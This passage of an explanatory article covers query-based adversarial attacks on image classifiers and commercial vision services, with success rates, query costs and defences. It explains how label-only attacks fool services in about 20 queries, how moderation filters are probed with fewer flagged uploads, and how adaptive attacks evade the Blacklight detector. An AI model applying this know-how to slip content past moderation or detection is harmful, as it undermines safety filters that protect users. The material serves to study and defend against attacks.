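where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is not. For a targeted attack, φ is +1 only for the target label. Finally, they move the image in the direction v, which leads away from the boundary into the region of wrong labels. They halve this step until the label is wrong, and the next binary search brings the image back to a part of the boundary that should lie closer to the original.

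The earlier example with two pixel values shows how v can point close to the direction of the true gradient. Suppose the image lies exactly on the boundary and the label is wrong whenever 0.4a − 0.2b is positive. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a wrong label, while (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) do not. The Boundary Attack would discard the last two. HopSkipJump reverses their signs to get (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the average of all four is (1, 0). The true gradient is (0.4, −0.2), so the estimate misses the smaller component, but its cosine with the gradient is still 0.89. With many random patterns instead of four fixed ones, these errors average out. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected direction of v approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks.

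In practice the binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so more than half of the answers are +1. The attack subtracts their average from each answer φ to reduce the resulting noise.

Yes-or-no answers at the boundary give almost as much information about direction as scores do. The first round uses 100 patterns. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the estimate v typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gradient. If the attacker could see the exact score change for each pattern, the cosine would be about 0.026. The number of patterns grows in proportion to the square root of the round number, so the estimates become more accurate as the image gets closer to the original.

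Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance from the original after a given number of queries.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
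| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

In the untargeted test, HopSkipJump came closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. A distance of 2.30 is a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 steps out of 255 per pixel value. HopSkipJump can also send all the queries for each estimate at once, whereas the Boundary Attack needs each answer before choosing the next image.

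One version of HopSkipJump minimises the largest change to any pixel value, which allows a rough comparison with NES. In untargeted attacks, the median size of that change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. NES, with access to all the scores, used an average of 1,735 queries to stay within 0.05 on the images where it succeeded. The networks and images differed, but hiding the scores evidently no longer made untargeted attacks much harder. Targeted attacks still benefited from scores. HopSkipJump's median change was 0.091 after 20,000 queries, while NES had reached 0.05 with a median of 11,550 queries.

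HopSkipJump also works better against defences that hide the gradient than against those that move the boundary. On a distilled MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. On a network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11% with 50,000 queries. A third defence took a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of each image. Its answers varied near the boundary, which made the binary search unstable, but an attack with a coarser search succeeded on 82% of images after 2,000 queries.

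Both boundary-following attacks depend on repeated queries near the decision boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a provider could restrict such queries, or return "unknown" when the classifier has little confidence in any label. An "unknown" answer would hinder an attacker who needs a particular wrong label, but it would not stop one who only wants a logo to go unrecognised, which counted as a success in the Clarifai tests.

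## How many queries does it take to fool a commercial service, and can the provider stop it?

In tests published in 2026, an attacker who used no scores needed only about 20 queries to make Google Cloud Vision give a picture a wrong top label. Making a classifier return a specific label chosen by the attacker takes far more queries. Providers can make attacks harder, but none of the defences discussed below reliably stops an attack that uses few queries and only needs some wrong label.

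### The first cheaper attacks on live services

In 2018 Bhagoji and colleagues used about 200 queries per image to attack Clarifai's moderation models, which sort pictures into classes such as "safe" and "not safe for work". Their score-based attack measured slopes, as ZOO does, but it shifted groups of pixel values at once, so each pair of queries covered a group instead of a single value. On a model with two classes, such an attack is both targeted and untargeted.

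Also in 2018, Guo, Frank and Weinberger fooled Google Cloud Vision with about 1,000 queries in an untargeted, label-only attack. They used the Boundary Attack but replaced its pixel-by-pixel noise with low-frequency noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together.

SimBA, a score-based attack that Guo, Gardner and colleagues published in 2019, changes an image along one random direction at a time and keeps each change that lowers the original labels' scores. They reported that untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision succeeded for 70% of images within 5,000 queries, counting an attack as successful only if the image's three highest original labels had disappeared. The low-frequency attack succeeded on 25% of images in the same test, so its figure of 1,000 queries probably describes favourable cases.

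### Why smooth noise and sign searches save queries

Smooth noise works better because neighbouring pixels often affect a score in the same direction. Suppose that raising any of the 64 values in an 8 × 8 block of one colour channel by ε raises a wrong label's score by the same small amount. If the attacker shifts each value up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about √64 = 8 times that amount. If the attacker raises all 64 values together, the score rises by 64 times that amount. The attacker also has fewer directions to work out, because a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values but only 2,352 such blocks.

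An attacker can also use fewer queries by searching only for the sign of each change. An attacker who knew the gradient and had to keep every change within a bound ε would normally change each value by the full ε, up or down depending only on the sign of the gradient. RayS, a label-only attack by Chen and Gu (2020), starts with all signs positive. It flips the signs in one half of the image, keeps the flip if the label now changes at a smaller distance from the original image, and moves on to quarters, eighths and smaller parts.

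The earlier image with two pixel values shows how much flipping a sign can help. The target label's score rises by 0.4a − 0.2b when the two values change by a and b. Suppose the label changes once the score has risen by 0.03. With both signs positive, both values must rise by 0.15. With the second sign flipped, the first value only has to rise by 0.05 and the second fall by 0.05. One query with the flipped sign at a distance just below 0.15 is enough to show that the flip helps, because the label has already changed there.

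Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, combined the two ideas. Their attack starts from noise with roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture, which takes no queries to make. It then flips the signs of whole patches, so it has about 6,000 to 20,000 patches to search instead of 150,528 values. On a ResNet-50, their starting noise had to reach an average of only 0.078 per pixel value before the label changed, compared with 0.315 for uniform random noise.

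Real gradients are less smooth than in the block example. Liu and colleagues found that the strongest 2% of gradient values in convolutional networks tend to change sign from one pixel to the next. Smooth noise is a good start, but the search still has to find this finer structure.

### The 2026 tests on four services

Liu and colleagues ran untargeted, label-only attacks on Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu. One variant uses a fixed block size for the starting noise, and the other uses its first queries to choose a block size for each image. The table gives the results at ε = 0.05.

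| Service | Success, fixed size | Median queries | Success, size chosen per image | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 91% | 22 | 100% | 21 |
| Imagga | 90% | 6 | 100% | 23 |
| Tencent | 67% | 10 | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 88% | 9 | 90% | 21 |

ADBA, a 2025 attack that refines RayS, succeeded on 53% of images on Google and 33% on Tencent at the same bound. With ε = 0.1, both new variants succeeded on at least 94% of images on every service.

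An attack counted as a success if the top label differed from the picture's correct label. Liu and colleagues generally used 200 images per test, but they don't say how many images or what query limit they used for the commercial services. Their success rates on the services are all whole percentages, while many from the 200-image tests end in .5, so the commercial tests may have used fewer images.

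The missing cap matters because the medians cover only successful attacks, so a low cap would exclude slower attacks and lower the median. This cannot explain the 100% success rate on Google, where attacks took 19 queries on average.

That average is surprisingly low, given that the same variant needed an average of 180 queries against a local copy of ResNet-50, where it succeeded on every image. Choosing the block size uses most of the first 20 queries, so on Google the attack often finished almost as soon as the main search began.

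### What counts as fooling a service?

Google's service may look easier to fool than ResNet-50 because its labels overlap. For the altered picture of the skiers, it returned "dog" and "dog like mammal" with nearly equal scores. A small change can swap the order of two labels with scores this close, and a test based only on the top label may then record an error that few customers would notice. Ilyas and colleagues ruled out such swaps in their rifle example.

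Services' labels also differ from the reference labels on some unaltered images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), Alibaba's service labelled 81.3% of the clean test images correctly, Huawei's 64.3%, Baidu's 48.5% and Tencent's 47%. Unless researchers first remove the images a service already gets wrong, more than half of the images in such a test on Tencent's service would count as successful attacks before anyone had altered them.

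A stricter test counts an attack as successful only if the correct label has left the top five. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports both measures for transfer attacks on 60 images sent to Baidu, whose service recognises more than 100,000 categories. Comparable figures for the 2026 query attacks would show how many of their successes did more than reorder the top five labels.

Random noise can also fool these services without any search. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) reports that impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into bright or dark specks, fooled Google's service at an average density of 14.25%. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), random noise succeeded nearly 100% of the time against Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, but Amazon still labelled more than half of the altered images correctly.

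A person would easily see this noise. The weakest Gaussian noise in the 2019 test had a standard deviation of about 0.22 per pixel value, more than four times the largest change that Liu and colleagues allowed in their main tests. Liu and colleagues used their queries to find a less visible change. The query count hardly matters to someone who only needs an image filter to miss a picture and does not mind a grainy result.

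### Targeted attacks without scores

The figure of 20 queries does not apply to targeted attacks. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied targeted label-only attacks on local networks, with budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries. Their attack also searches over signs, but it must first find a pattern of signs that leads to the target class.

For each original picture, they took another picture that already had the target label and recorded whether each pixel value in the original would have to rise or fall to match it. They then moved all the original's pixel values in those directions by the same amount, and tried 200 different amounts. On ImageNet, only 10.1% of these patterns produced the target label at any of these amounts. Patterns based on pictures of other classes did so 0.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figures were 38.7% and 21.5%.

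If each try is independent, an attacker would therefore have to try about ten reference pictures on average to find a usable pattern for an ImageNet network. They can then start shrinking the change to an acceptable size. An untargeted attacker can often skip this search because almost any strong pattern eventually leads to some wrong label.

### Do tests on local models overstate the danger?

Most researchers test attacks on a network running on their own machine and change its input values directly. A customer of a commercial service uploads an image file, which the service decodes and usually resizes. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, measured the difference by putting well-known public networks behind their own cloud service. They attacked 1,000 images with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image.

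Two of the three score-based attacks, the Square Attack and the "bandits" attack from *Prior Convictions*, did clearly worse against the cloud service. The Square Attack changes square patches of the image, while bandits improves on NES by reusing earlier gradient estimates. Both had to search the full-size image, which has more values, and resizing discards some of the changes. The third attack, SimBA, succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting, so its success rate could not have fallen much.

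JPEG compression is another obstacle for attackers. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used several score-based attacks to make a local network classify cats as dogs, then saved 150 images from each attack as JPEG files. They counted an image as surviving if its score for the target class fell by less than 0.05. Only 2% of SimBA's images and 15% of the Square Attack's survived, compared with 19% for their own attack, which smooths its gradient estimates. Without the smoothing, fewer than 1% of their attack's images survived.

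These survival rates apply to images that the attacker compresses only at the end. Someone attacking a live service can send compressed files from the first query, so every answer reflects the effect of compression. This makes the search harder, but any successful image the attacker finds has already fooled the real service.

The two sets of evidence are consistent because fine, carefully tuned noise loses much of its strength before it reaches a commercial classifier, whereas the coarse patterns in the 2026 attack are more likely to survive. Older query counts from local tests are probably too low for live services, but this doesn't cast doubt on the 2026 results, which came from the services themselves.

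### Some queries cost more than others

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argued in 2023 that queries to services that look for forbidden content should not all count equally. An attacker who wants a banned picture to pass as harmless must send many versions of it, and each one that the service recognises as banned may bring a warning, a slower connection or a suspended account. Queries that come back as "safe" carry no such penalty.

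Attacks that follow the decision boundary get many uploads flagged, because roughly half of their test images fall on the banned side. An attack with 1,000 queries might produce 500 flagged uploads. If the service suspends an account after ten flagged uploads, the attacker needs 50 accounts, however cheap each query is.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing label-only attacks and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though the redesigned attacks often needed many more queries in total. Salmani and colleagues (2026) combined flagged and unflagged queries into a weighted total and reduced it by up to 40% in some settings. Even a reduction by a factor of 7.3 would leave 68 of the 500 flagged uploads. A moderation service that acts on its own flags is therefore much better protected than its query counts suggest. A general labelling service has no banned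 answers, so it lacks this protection.

### Hiding scores, charging and limiting queries

The simplest defence is to return less information. In the 2018 tests on Inception-v3, a targeted attack needed more than 200 times as many queries when all scores were hidden. Hiding scores does little against untargeted attacks now that label-only methods can succeed in about 20 queries. It also denies the scores to paying customers.

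Prices no longer deter anyone from a short attack. In 2025 Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for labelling, after 1,000 free images a month. At that rate 21 queries cost about three cents, and the free allowance covers attacks on 47 pictures. The 2018 targeted attack that worked without scores took 2.7 million queries, which would cost about $4,050. General-purpose AI models that accept images cost about the same per query. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) puts the cost of 121 queries at $0.15 to $0.21 on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about $1.24 to $1.74 per 1,000.

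Rate limits have the same weakness. At Google's default limit in 2025 of 1,800 requests a minute, 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours, but an attack with 21 queries would not be delayed. When Wu and colleagues timed Google's service, each query took about 0.45 seconds, so 21 consecutive queries take less than ten seconds. Twenty requests sent together came back in 1.1 seconds. On their own service, attacking several images in parallel cut the total time to about a fifth. A limit low enough to stop a 21-query attack would also block ordinary customers who want to sort an album of photos.

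### Making the classifier harder to fool

A provider can also filter noise from an image before classifying it. In the 2017 test on Google, a noise filter mostly restored the original labels of images altered with impulse noise. Such filters remove isolated specks, but a smooth pattern is more likely to pass through because it looks much more like part of the picture.

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly creates adversarial examples against the current version of the network and trains it to label them correctly. Unlike defensive distillation, this moves the decision boundary away from ordinary images.

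Liu and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network trained in this way, using at most 1,000 queries per image. At ε = 0.05, their better variant succeeded on 50.5% of images, compared with 97.5% for the better variant on an ordinary ResNet-50. On a hardened CIFAR-10 network, the success rate fell to 22.5%.

The protection from adversarial training depends heavily on the size of the change. The ImageNet network's training covered changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The attack succeeded on 28% of images at that size and on 87% at 0.10. Adversarial training also usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures, so defending against a few customers worsens the results for all of them. It still has the best evidence among defences that alter the classifier.

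### Recognising an attack from its queries

An attacker's queries are unusual because nearly all of them are versions of the same picture. Stateful detection stores information about past queries and flags new ones that resemble them too closely. Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares short fingerprints of the images instead of the full images. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, cuts the resulting list into overlapping stretches and computes a short code, called a hash, for each stretch. Identical stretches give identical hashes. The service keeps a selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query when its fingerprint shares too many hashes with an earlier one.

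Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight with an alarm threshold of 25 matches and a limit of 100 queries per image. It caught five of the six earlier attacks every time and the sixth 95% of the time, on average within 2 to 11 queries. HopSkipJump, for instance, was caught after nine queries and never succeeded.

The two unmodified versions of their own attack did better. Blacklight detected 78% and 76.5% of the attempts, but 22% and 24.5% of the images fooled the classifier before Blacklight raised an alarm. A detector that compares each query with earlier ones has fewer to compare when an attack is short.

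Adaptive attacks have evaded such detectors completely. A modified version of the 2026 attack fooled the classifier on 41% to 43% of images within 100 queries without triggering the detector.

Some detectors examine each image by itself. Panebianco and colleagues trained one to recognise the traces that attacks leave in an image's mix of coarse and fine detail. It detected 91% of the Square Attack's images with very few false alarms, but it could not tell images made by the team's own attack from unaltered ones.

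False alarms limit how harshly a provider can respond. Honest customers also send near-identical pictures, such as frames from a security camera, bursts from a phone or several crops of one product photo. If a service handles a million images a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it gets 1,000 false alarms daily. Suspending an account at the first alarm would drive away many ordinary customers, but waiting for several alarms gives a 20-query attack time to finish.
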